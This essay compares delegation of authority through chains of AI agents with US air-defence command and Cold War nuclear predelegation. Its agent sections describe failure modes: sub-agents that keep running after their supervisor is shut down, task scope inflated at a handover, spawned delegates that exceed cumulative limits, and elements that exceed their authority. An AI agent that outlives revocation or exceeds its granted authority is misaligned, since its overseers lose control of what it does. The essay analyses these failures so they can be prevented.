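# How far authority to act should be delegated down a chain of automated systems

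## What it means to pass authority down a chain

Someone who has the right to do a thing delegates authority by permitting another to do it on their behalf. Owners delegate to managers, and generals to colonels. People now also delegate to AI agents, which are language models that choose a series of actions towards a goal and carry them out with tools. An agent can instruct further agents, so authority that began with one person may end up with a system that person has never heard of. Whoever sets up such a chain has to decide how far the authority may pass.

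Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an agent to refund £40 to a customer who has returned a kettle. This refund agent instructs an accounts agent to find the sale in the books, and the accounts agent then instructs a payment agent to send the money. The owner is the *principal*, the person or body from whom authority to act originally comes. The *delegation chain* runs from her through the refund agent and the accounts agent to the payment agent. Its *depth*, the number of handovers between the principal and the system that acts, is three. If the refund agent had paid the customer itself, the depth would have been one. Engineers call an agent that divides a task and hands out parts of it an *orchestrator*, and an agent that receives such a part a *sub-agent*. The accounts agent is partly both, because it takes instructions from the refund agent and gives them to the payment agent.

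*Scope* is which actions a delegate may take, on which targets or resources, for how long and at what cost. The payment agent's scope might be a single payment of up to £40, to this customer's card, before midnight. *Attenuation* is the rule that no handover may pass on more authority than the delegator holds. Bucci and Lu point out in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that without such limits authority may grow as it spreads through a system.

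The rule exposes a fault in the shop's chain. The accounts agent needs only to read the books, but with read access alone it has no right to make payments and so can't pass one on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the similar example of a summarising agent, which should not inherit the right to write. The owner could fix the fault by giving the accounts agent a payment right that it never needs for its own work. Or the refund agent could instruct the payment agent directly, which cuts the depth to two and raises the refund agent's *fan-out*, the number of delegates that one delegator directs at once. The owner could also separate the right to grant a permission from the permission itself. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero suggest this in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, because an agent may be competent to do a job and still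 be a poor judge of which other agents to trust with it.

*Revocation* is taking back authority already granted, including from delegates further down the chain. If the owner learns that the kettle was never returned and cancels the refund, the cancellation has to reach the payment agent. Stopping the refund agent may not be enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervising agent that someone shuts down while its sub-agents "continue running invisibly and ungoverned". A delegate may also have several delegators. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of current proposals, describes a scheme called VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent line of authorisation remains valid. Under that scheme, the owner could cancel the refund and the payment agent would still pay her suppliers. Even a well-designed revocation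 can arrive late. Bucci and Lu consider the race between revocation and action unavoidable, and want rules set in advance on whether an action already under way may finish.

### Task, authority and answerability

Delegated authority is the right to do what a delegated task requires. Whoever delegates the task or the authority remains answerable for the outcome.

An agent can have a task without the authority to carry it out, or authority that its task doesn't require. The accounts agent might be asked to find the sale but have no login to the books, in which case it fails harmlessly. The payment agent would be dangerous if it still held last month's bank credentials when its only task was to check a card number. Bucci and Lu distinguish authority from capability, which is whatever a system is technically able to do. A human professional usually understands that being able to do something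 doesn't mean being allowed to do it. Software needs explicit controls to keep it within its authority, and without them it will act up to the limit of its capability.

The task also tends to change as it passes down the chain, while the credential stays the same. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a pattern in which the orchestrator summarises the user's request and gives a partial description to a sub-agent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the user. If the £40 became £400 in the summary, the bank would still receive a valid credential and a well-formed payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends checking every privileged action against current authority when it is taken, and never accepting another agent's output as proof of permission.

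The U.S. Army's command doctrine, *ADP 6-0* (2019), defines authority as "the right and power to judge, act, or command". A commander may delegate authority but remains accountable to superiors for what subordinates do with it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposed legal architecture for autonomous systems, applies the same rule to software. Each delegation issues a credential with narrower authority, and the same accountable officer stays at the root of the record.

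Tomašev and colleagues note that in commerce, by contrast, liability follows the contracts: a client claims against the contractor, who claims against the subcontractor. They want chains of agents to work the same way. That seems plausible where a company is responsible for each agent, but it does little for the shop owner, who ends up answerable for all three agents because they have no money or licence to lose. Tomašev and colleagues concede that nobody can reasonably expect a user to audit a distant sub-delegate, and they warn against placing a person in the chain merely to take the blame. Their proposed "liability firebreaks" limit a chain's depth without setting a maximum number of links. At each firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority.

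### Approval control and veto control

A system under *approval control* waits for a person's consent before it acts, while one under *veto control* acts unless someone objects in time. The payment agent could prepare the £40 refund and wait for the owner's consent, or it could tell her that the money will go at five o'clock unless she objects. If she is asleep and doesn't reply, the agent sends the money only under veto control.

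The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system can operate in two modes. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, describes them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if a human operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Human headquarters use the same two arrangements. In the US Army's air-defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), "centralized" control means that a unit asks a higher level for permission to fire, and "decentralized" control means that the higher level watches and steps in by exception.

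A veto works only if the person notices what is happening, understands it, decides, and gets the order to the acting system before the action is complete. If the owner takes four minutes to see the message and two more to work out that something is wrong, she cannot stop a payment that clears in five. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), an operator has a real capacity to intervene only if there is enough time to understand the incoming information and decide.

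Veto control depends on a person responding in time, but it also tends to slow that response. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in its design standard for automation that users cannot stay aware of a system passively, and that less active involvement may mean slower responses in an emergency. A person with a veto has little to do until they must act fast. Hawley reached a similar view from Patriot, whose crews had to stay vigilant for long periods and had few chances to influence the result in automatic mode. He goes further than most and doubts that anyone can reasonably expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

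Each handover adds a little more delay, since a warning has to travel up the chain and the order to stop has to travel down. It also matters whether "stop" covers actions already under way. The U.S. Army has separate orders for the two cases. "Cease engagement" halts the firing sequence but lets missiles already in flight continue, while "hold fire" also requires the unit to prevent those missiles from intercepting, if technically possible. The shop owner would need two similar instructions, one to send no more refunds and another to recall the one already sent.

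Approval control breaks down when there are too many requests. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply, and to approve them by reflex. Tomašev and colleagues share this concern, and would let routine steps proceed without approval so that people can focus on uncertain or critical ones. An owner who approves two hundred requests a day by reflex has in effect granted a standing permission, but she is recorded as having approved each payment.

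### A weapons chain beside a software chain

Air defence has used chains of authority that end in a machine for decades. In a US theatre of war, the joint force commander assigns an area air defence commander, who controls fire from the ground at aircraft and missiles. That commander can keep engagement authority, the power to permit fire at a particular target, or pass it down to a regional or sector commander, a battalion, a battery or a small team. When a Patriot battery is in automatic mode, the last link in the chain is its fire-control computer.

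In both the U.S. Army's chain and the shop's, a principal who will never see the particular case sets limits in advance, those limits pass down the chain, and a machine applies them. Both chains also allow authority to be delegated further for some actions than for others. The Army can set one level of authorisation for ballistic missiles and another for aircraft, much as the shop's owner might let any agent in the chain read her accounts but only the refund agent spend money.

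A chain of automated agents can grow much more easily than a military one. Mönch's *2018 AUSA Global Force Symposium & Exposition End-of-Day Report* (2018) states that the Army had 15 Patriot battalion headquarters, each linked to four of its 60 fire units, a ratio that began to fall in 2017. Each unit is expensive and needs a trained crew, whereas an orchestrator can start another sub-agent in moments. Attenuation, the rule that an agent can pass on no more authority than it holds, does not by itself limit the combined authority of those sub-agents. If the refund agent may spend £40 and passes exactly that authority to ten payment agents, each handover obeys the rule, but together the ten can spend £400. The limit has to apply to the total. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a security design for systems of several agents, therefore has the surrounding infrastructure track cumulative effects, rather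 than the agents themselves.

Both chains can act faster than a person can follow, but for different reasons. In air defence the enemy chooses the moment of attack, and Hawley judges the engagement of a ballistic missile too complex and too short for a human to take part directly. Waiting for approval may mean that the missile lands. The shop has no such deadline. If the refund waits until the morning, the result is a slightly annoyed customer, and a good deal of office work is like this. So the strongest military argument for giving up approval control, that there is no time for it, often does not apply to software agents.

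Reversibility varies more in software than in air defence. An operator may be able to abort a missile for a few seconds, but cannot undo an intercept. Software agents take both reversible actions, such as drafting an email, and irreversible ones, such as sending it. Tomašev and colleagues would let the system reassign a failed task automatically if its effects are reversible, but would have it stop or turn to a human if they are irreversible and the stakes are high. One chain may well include both kinds of action, which is a reason to set limits by action as well as by agent.

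The largest difference is that a software delegate may be able to create new delegates. A battery commander cannot create a second battery, and Patriot's fire-control computer does not create delegates of its own. An AI agent with the right tool can start further agents, and South finds that such chains lack clear mechanisms for narrowing scope as they grow. This difference from military systems may not last. Hepworth and colleagues propose treating machines as subordinates who act within a human commander's intent. *Law at the Speed of AI* already lists the hazard that an orchestrating system creates sub-agents or directs a swarm, and one element then exceeds its authority or keeps operating after the orchestrator is lost. It responds to this hazard with an old legal rule that a delegate may not delegate further without authority to do so.

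When a U.S. Army fire unit loses contact, its commander takes full responsibility and continues under the last directives received and the existing rules of engagement (the orders stating when, where, against whom and with what limits a force may fire). When a sub-agent's orchestrator fails, there is no officer to take over, so the sub-agent's designers must have decided beforehand whether it stops.

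### How deep and how wide

A principal must decide how many handovers to allow, which sets the depth of the chain, and how much scope to pass at each one. A single agent with full access to a shop's bank account at depth one can do far more harm than a read-only agent at depth five. That may be why *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which sets out several types of delegation for AI agents, makes a maximum depth optional, and why *Bounded Agents* treats depth as one of six ceilings, alongside others on irreversible effects and computing cost. Depth still matters because instructions lose detail at each handover, and the principal finds it harder to see what agents at the far end are doing or to call them back.

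Recent writing on AI agents leans towards a general approach of keeping a record of the chain, narrowing the scope of authority at every handover and tying authority to a particular task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes this as a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. It also leaves open how to express a task's scope precisely enough for a machine and clearly enough for the person granting the authority.

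Older and less direct evidence can help, within limits. Military rules and archives show what organisations chose when a bad delegation could kill, though a written rule does not prove that anyone followed it or that it worked. Accident investigators can trace a failure link by link, but they mostly study chains that failed. Theories of organisation and law explain when a delegator gains by giving up control, but their assumptions about motives may not fit software. A formal model can prove that no delegate exceeds the permission granted at the top, but not whether anyone should have granted it. Experiments can measure what goes wrong at a handover, but they use either volunteers in artificial settings or AI models that are soon replaced. The limits in agent products of 2026 show what their makers were willing to release, and cost may have shaped those choices as much as safety did.

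## Military rules on who may authorise fire

Two kinds of order determine whether a soldier may fire at an aircraft. Rules of engagement set when, where and against whom a force may fight. Air-defence control orders specify which commander may decide to fire at a particular aircraft, and how certain that commander must be about what it is. Most of the rules below are American because the United States publishes much of its doctrine on both.

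### Rules of engagement

US forces start from standing rules, which the Secretary of Defense approves. Commanders adapt these to a mission through "supplemental measures", which grant or restrict particular uses of force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the air-defence doctrine for all the US services, lets commanders at every level write rules for their own forces, provided these comply with the rules of more senior commanders. A colonel can therefore add restrictions to a general's rules but cannot remove any, which is the same principle as attenuation.

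The standing rules reserve certain supplemental measures for the Secretary of Defense and others for the combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in each part of the world. Commanders further down may use the remaining measures unless a superior has withheld them. Nobody may cross a national border without specific authorisation, and this can apply to a missile battery firing across one. Superiors can grant the permission in advance, to take effect once hostilities have begun or under stated conditions.

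A commander who needs more authority must request mission-specific rules through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the Secretary of Defense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff urge commanders to anticipate what they will need so that staff can get it approved in time. Coalitions tend to be slower because a local commander may have no power to speak for their government. Some governments also join only on condition that their forces stay out of certain operations.

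The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (2009), which military lawyers from several countries wrote for the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, presents the same structure as a menu. The drafter picks a numbered rule, chooses wording that prohibits or permits the action, and fills in blanks such as the area or the type of target. The resulting rules resemble a software permissions file, except that a person has to interpret them.

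Self-defence follows separate rules. A US unit commander always keeps the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The response must be proportionate, and the unit should try to calm the situation first if it has time. According to the Joint Chiefs, the right also covers defending other US forces nearby and anyone else the mission's rules name. But the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding advisory, warns that self-defence may not extend to defending others, and refers commanders to their special instructions. National laws on self-defence also differ, and the Sanremo handbook leaves each force to follow its own country's law.

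The right of self-defence is the only power in the chain that superiors do not delegate. It leaves much to the judgement of whoever is under threat, because a commander has to infer hostile intent from behaviour. AI agents have no comparable right, and a designer who copied the rule into software would give an agent a power that nobody above it could narrow.

### From the area commander to the firing unit

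The area air defence commander may propose dividing a large theatre into regions, and regions into sectors, each with its own commander. If engagement authority passes from the joint force commander through area, region, sector and battalion to a fire unit, it is handed over five times. Switching a Patriot battery to automatic mode adds a sixth handover, from the crew to the machine.

The Joint Chiefs set no maximum depth of delegation, but say a control centre should keep engagement authority if it can manage the battle adequately itself. For ballistic missiles, they instead want authority at the lowest practical level because there is so little time. The U.S. Air Force applies this preference for the lowest practical level to air-defence authorities in general, within limits set by the joint force commander. Under the Joint Chiefs' test, a sector headquarters that is coping well would therefore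 keep its authority over aircraft, even if the batteries below it were able to exercise that authority. Under the Air Force's approach, the same authority could be delegated to the batteries.

A transfer of authority requires acknowledgement as well as an order. If a radar aircraft temporarily takes over a sector from a ground control centre, the centre, the aircraft, the units below them and the next headquarters up must all acknowledge the change, and must do so again when the centre takes the sector back. Everyone who might act on the old arrangement has then confirmed that it is over. Chains of software agents often lack this confirmation, as with the sub-agents that kept running after someone had shut down their supervisor.

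The Joint Chiefs of Staff also separate the authority to identify, to commit and to engage. *Identification authority* is the power to classify an unknown aircraft, for instance as friendly, neutral or hostile. *Commit authority* is the power to prepare to engage, by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a battery to track and target. Commit authority does not include engagement authority, and a commander who holds both must still decide to engage as a separate step. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2007) added a significant discussion of these authorities when it replaced a text from 1999.

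As a conflict develops, the joint force commander may give regional and sector commanders the authority to commit fighters, while engagement authority stays with the area commander or higher. The aim is to prevent a junior headquarters from widening the war by mistake. It also saves time, since the fighter is already in position when the decision to engage comes.

Whether a unit may fire often depends on how the target has been identified. Positive identification relies on evidence such as a visual sighting or a coded electronic reply. Under procedural identification, controllers presume that an aircraft is friendly while it keeps to the agreed routes, heights and times, and they may presume that it is hostile if it breaks the rules and nothing else identifies it. Patriot and the Navy's Aegis ships can also assign identities automatically. This is faster, but the Joint Chiefs warn that it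 can lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians. A person who holds engagement authority may therefore be acting on an identification made by a machine.

### One aircraft under three control statuses

The area commander sets a *weapons control status*, which determines how sure units must be before they fire. Under *weapons free*, a unit may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly. Under *weapons tight*, the normal status, it may fire only at targets that meet the current rules for identifying a target as hostile. Under *weapons hold*, it may fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority. Commanders can set different statuses for aircraft and ballistic missiles, for different weapons and for different areas.

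*Fire control orders* apply to particular targets. "Engage" directs or authorises a unit to fire at a target. "Cease engagement" and "hold fire" both order the unit to stop firing at it, but they differ in what happens to missiles already in flight.

Suppose a missile unit detects an aircraft heading for an air base. The aircraft is outside the approved routes and does not answer the electronic challenge. Nobody has identified it, and it has not attacked anyone. The unit is under decentralised control, so it may fire within the limits of its weapons control status without asking permission for each target.

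| Status | Unit in contact with headquarters | Unit out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | It may not fire unless a higher authority orders it to. | It may not fire, and no order can reach it. |
| Weapons tight | It may not fire while the aircraft is unknown. It may fire if someone with identification authority declares the aircraft hostile. | It may fire only if its commander can establish, under the existing rules, that the aircraft is hostile. |
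| Weapons free | It may fire. Headquarters can still stop it. | It may fire under the existing rules, and headquarters cannot stop it. |

If the aircraft attacks the unit, the unit may defend itself in all six cases.

The right status depends on who is in the aircraft. Weapons hold may let an enemy bomber reach the base, while weapons free may kill a friendly pilot whose transponder is broken. Weapons tight protects that pilot only as well as the identification rules do. If those rules allow controllers to presume that a silent aircraft outside its route is hostile, the pilot becomes a lawful target under weapons tight too.

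A unit that loses contact keeps its weapons status, but the practical effect of that status changes. A unit under weapons hold can no longer receive an order to fire, so the status is stricter in practice. Weapons free becomes more dangerous because nobody can correct the unit's mistakes.

The change is greater for a unit under centralised control. If its radio link fails, its commander takes over responsibility for engagements and no longer needs approval, although the control status still applies. In the example, an isolated unit under weapons tight could fire if its commander judged the aircraft hostile, though an hour earlier it would have needed approval.

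An isolated unit may also be following orders that headquarters has since changed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that US forces generally announce control status by voice and text chat, not over the data links that carry the radar picture. A unit that has lost voice and chat but still receives radar data does not meet the definition of being out of contact, yet it may miss a change from weapons free to weapons tight. An expiry time reduces this risk. If headquarters declared weapons free only until noon, the unit knows when the permission ends even if headquarters cannot reach it.

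Warnings of attack are issued separately from permission to fire. Regional and sector commanders may declare a higher state of warning than the area commander has set, but not a lower one. A higher warning should lead commanders to reconsider their control status and readiness, but should not by itself trigger any particular action. A false alarm at one headquarters therefore does not automatically give every battery below it permission to fire.

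### Limits by target, place, time and expected harm

Commanders divide authority to fire by type of target as well as by rank. In a typical division given by the Joint Chiefs, the smallest short-range units may engage cruise missiles and drones, and surface-to-air missile units may engage ballistic missiles, while authority to engage enemy aircraft normally stays at sector level or higher. This roughly reflects how much time is available and how much harm a mistake could do. Units have no time to ask permission to engage a ballistic missile, which has nobody on board, but they often have some time with an aircraft, which may carry a friendly crew.

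*Maneuver Short Range Air Defense in Brigade Combat Team Operations* (Rodriguez, 2025) reproduces an order of this kind from an exercise at the US Army's National Training Center in California, where Rodriguez is the senior air-defence trainer. The commander of each air-defence vehicle could engage helicopters and small drones but had to report every engagement. Brigade headquarters kept authority over aeroplanes and larger drones. Helicopters fly low and can appear at short range, which presumably leaves a vehicle commander no time to ask permission. The harm a mistake could do does not fully explain the division, since helicopters carry crews too. Rodriguez also quotes the 2024 edition of the joint doctrine, which lists the same levels of command that may hold engagement authority.

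Commanders set limits by place through engagement zones, each of which gives one type of weapon the main responsibility for a block of airspace. They may declare weapons free around important government sites while the surrounding area stays at weapons tight or weapons hold. The edges of zones are a weak point because an enemy aircraft can cross from one sector into another during an engagement. Planners may therefore create buffer zones in which one sector can authorise fire in its neighbour's airspace.

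Authority to fire can also be limited in time. Levels of control may change during an operation, and a temporary transfer ends when the original holder takes the authority back. Commanders can withdraw authority mid-campaign, as they did from Patriot units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Rules can require approval from the most senior level when expected harm is high. In the same invasion, US air commanders needed the approval of Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Michael Gordon reported in the *New York Times* that July that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all were approved. The review may still have prevented some strikes, if commanders held back those they expected Rumsfeld to refuse. But requiring approval from someone more senior doesn't necessarily make refusal more likely.

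Authority to release the interceptors that defend the US homeland against long-range ballistic missiles originates with the President, although the engagement may last only minutes. So a short deadline does not always lead to delegation. To cope with the short time, the Joint Chiefs have commanders plan and rehearse the whole response in advance.

### Drones over US bases

Inside the United States, a base commander who wants to shoot down a drone normally acts under standing rules for the use of force or under federal law, rather than on authority from a wartime commander. Until recently the drone had to be inside the installation's fence line, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon expands counter-drone authorities beyond ‘fence line’*. Pentagon guidance announced in January 2026 removed that limit. It also counts unauthorised surveillance of a designated facility as a threat, so a commander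 may act against a surveillance drone even if it does nothing else. The civilian heads of the armed services now decide which installations qualify for this protection.

The guidance leaves installation commanders in the same place in the chain but widens their authority, partly by broadening the definition of a threat. Once surveillance counts as a threat, the power to act against threats covers many more drones without any further delegation. An AI agent with permission to block "suspicious" payments could gain authority in the same way if someone broadened the meaning of "suspicious".

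Commanders saw a need for more freedom. Breaking Defense puts the number of reported drone incursions over US military installations at 230 in the year to September 2024 and about 420 in the following year. These figures do not show how many of the drones were hostile. The guidance does not state how far beyond the fence a commander may act. An Army spokesperson said that commanders should coordinate any action outside it, and the general in charge of the Army-led counter-drone task force said they first take their defence plans to the civil aviation regulator. The U.S. Air Force had warned in April 2025 that coordination among local, state and federal agencies could delay a response unless commanders planned for it. Commanders may therefore be unable to use the wider authority quickly in the cases for which the Pentagon created it.

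### Rules on paper and units in the field

A manual can show who had authority to fire, but not whether the arrangement works under pressure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow a commander to depart from doctrine if the commander judges that exceptional circumstances require it. Several of the rules above also depend on skills that a manual cannot guarantee, such as recognising hostile intent or noticing that a control status is out of date.

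In the exercise that Rodriguez observed, the order about vehicle commanders was clear enough, but some of the people and information it relied on were missing. The brigade had received about two dozen shoulder-fired missile systems for soldiers who were not air-defence specialists. Nobody had included those soldiers in the air-defence plan or its system for reporting engagements, and it was unclear whether they had the training to use the weapons. The cell responsible for keeping headquarters informed about the airspace had too few people and too little training, so the battery lent it soldiers and did much of the cell's work. The battery's plan also left out the coordinating altitude, a height that helps to separate users of the airspace and affects who may engage what.

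Rodriguez nevertheless favours delegation. He found that battery commanders often had more detailed and more recent information than the division's air-defence headquarters, and thinks immediate decisions should be made at the lowest level. His evidence is one officer's account of an exercise, in which the organisers had adjusted engagement authority to suit the training objectives. Such an account can reveal a missing altitude or an untrained crew, but not how often a tired crew under real attack would misidentify a friendly aircraft.

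### Weapons that select their own targets

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, so a commander might exercise that judgement when switching the weapon on.

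The directive controls delegation mostly before a weapon reaches the field. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against very fast or very numerous attacks do not need these reviews if an operator supervises them and they select only objects, such as missiles, as targets. Testers must show that a weapon will complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended, and that it will stop or request an operator's input if it cannot.

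A rule dating from the 2012 edition covers lost contact with semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, which are meant to engage only targets that a person has selected. If such a weapon loses communications, it may continue with targets a person has already selected but must not select new ones. A human crew under centralised control, by contrast, gains discretion when its radio fails, because its commander is there to exercise it. The rule for weapons looks like the better model for a sub-agent that loses contact with its orchestrator. It would leave some work unfinished, but in an office that is usually tolerable.

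Fully autonomous weapons are most useful where that rule would hinder forces most. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group) argued in April 2026 that the case for autonomy is strongest, and the danger greatest, when communications are lost, because a weapon can then continue its mission but nobody can recall it. Older systems such as Patriot follow fixed rules that engineers can trace afterwards. Weapons built on machine learning can fail without warning in conditions that differ from their training data, and ARI expects enemies to create such conditions deliberately.

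ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could obtain waivers, and defensive systems with very little time to respond would be exempt. This minimum would be easy to write into software and to check. But it would not give operators better information, and ARI itself argues that supervision tends to become rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. The exemption would also cover much of air defence, where operators have the least time to think.

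International law may eventually set limits of its own. On 21 November 2026, the member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of government experts to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the states put off deciding whether it will be binding. Because the convention works by consensus, opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

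The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the outcome as a significant step after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules at once. It wants those rules to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. That phrase and the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" both leave open whether a person's decision to activate a weapon is enough, or whether a person must still be able to intervene when the weapon picks a target. The experts will have to address that question in their draft and then recommend whether states should make the result binding.

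## Advance permission to fire nuclear air-defence weapons

In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower allowed American commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies without asking him first. Historians call this *predelegation*, and it began with air defence. Much of the evidence comes from records that the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, persuaded the government to declassify.

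### Bombers that might arrive before an answer

In August 1954 Eisenhower asked James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of surprise attack. Anti-aircraft weapons of the time had trouble hitting fast, high-flying bombers, but a nuclear blast could destroy a bomber without a direct hit. In February 1955 Killian's panel recommended that nuclear warheads become the main armament of air defence, with "advance authority" to fire them at once. The panel doubted that officers could get the President's permission in the short time between detecting bombers and having to fire, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

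Eisenhower approved the authorisation on 18 April 1956. It covered air attacks on the United States, its territories and the coastal zones where aircraft had to identify themselves. By 1961 air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the US nuclear arsenal.

The administration meant to keep the permission secret, but in September 1957 General Earle Partridge, head of the Continental Air Defense Command, told *U.S. News & World Report* that he could use any weapon against a hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody". He expected to be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off". When the *New York Times* reported the story a year later, the Deputy Secretary of Defense pointed out that the Pentagon had already withdrawn permission to discuss the subject. Partridge replied that he had ignored the message because he couldn't tell from its wording whether it applied to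 his command. That message concerned only talking to reporters, but a badly worded order withdrawing permission to fire could fail in the same way.

### Who received the wider authority

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a broader authorisation, which *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* summarised in September 1958 for Gordon Gray, the President's national security adviser. The authorisation also covered responses to attacks by sea and attacks on US forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. It was to take effect only when the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and the President had approved them. That took until late 1959, and Eisenhower repeatedly asked for tighter wording.

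The 1957 authorisation let authority pass down to the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces, "but not below that". A later draft also allowed commanders of equivalent standing. Eisenhower wanted to add the words "as specifically approved by the President", according to Gray's notes in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray*. The general in charge of all US forces in Europe therefore could not pass his authority to the Seventh Army's commander unless Eisenhower had approved that officer as well.

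Burr (2001) reports in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* that Eisenhower thought giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

In 1977 Daniel Ellsberg, the former Defense Department analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, said that some field commanders as junior as majors had presidential authority to order a nuclear attack, according to NZPA's *Minor officers ‘had N-attack authority’*. The limit in the 1957 authorisation contradicts this, but it does not rule out a separate permission or an informal arrangement further down the chain of command. The released parts of Lay's summary give no lower limit for the air-defence permission of 1956.

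### What a commander could do

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, summarised the instructions in 1964. The table is based on the National Security Archive's account of his summary and of the earlier records.

| Situation | What a senior commander could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers approach the United States, or submarines prepare to launch missiles at it | Use nuclear weapons without consulting the President | Only against military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas |
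| Soviet forces attack US forces abroad | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces | Make every effort to consult the President first; no attack on Soviet territory unless the United States is also under attack |
| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States and nobody can reach the President | The head of Strategic Air Command could order an attack on Soviet territory | Only after making every effort to consult the President or a successor |

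The permission in the first row gave commanders the most freedom. Eisenhower thought that advance permission to strike military targets far from civilians was "a very much less serious matter". The permission in the second row was riskier because it applied even if the attack on US forces wasn't nuclear. Burr notes that if Soviet-led armies had overwhelmed US troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

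In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Strategic Air Command that the authority was also temporary, lasting only until someone could reach the President or a person empowered to act for him. They required commanders to make sure they did not assume it "through accident or misinformation".

Losing contact gave a commander more authority. The instruction to Atlantic Command, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, required its commander to try every available means of finding out whether an attack had happened. He could assume an attack on the United States only after establishing that communications were impossible. Communications can also fail for other reasons, such as a broken cable. The government still withholds most of the surrounding text. The instruction also told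 him to warn bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets, so he could still correct some mistakes after launch.

### Objections from inside the government

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the instructions to leak. Allied governments might then restrict the use of nuclear weapons from their territory, or expel US forces. His department also saw a political advantage in the President keeping control, though Dulles did not press the point. Lay questioned a rule letting officers assume an unidentified attacker was Soviet or a Soviet ally, since a Middle Eastern country might also attack US forces.

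Eisenhower approved the instructions despite objecting to much of the detail. One draft treated a submerged submarine trying to enter a major American port as an attack that could justify a nuclear response. He rejected the example because the Navy had other ways to deal with a submarine. He also wanted a commander to know for a fact that a nuclear attack had taken place, and recalled Orson Welles's radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners had taken for news. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, from December 1958, records him asking what a commander would do if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier. He did not want a small incident to grow into a major war.

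Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, his Secretary of Defense, argued that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the President should decide how to respond. But the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) records that in March 1964 McNamara recommended that President Johnson renew the instructions. Johnson did so with little change, and during the 1964 election campaign he publicly denied that any such authority existed.

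The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how hard it could be to narrow a standing permission. The rules for Florida allowed air-defence units to use only conventional explosives. General John Gerhart, who led the joint US-Canadian air-defence command, asked whether they overrode his advance authority to use nuclear weapons. He added that most units with Nike-Hercules, the Army's long-range anti-aircraft missile, had no conventional warheads. The Joint Chiefs replied that defences around Florida were to stay non-nuclear unless a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack. The battalion on its way to Florida could comply because all 72 of its missiles carried conventional warheads. An officer in the Joint Chiefs' war room then learned that 34 other sites had only two conventional warheads each. Extending the restriction to those sites would have left them almost nothing to fire.

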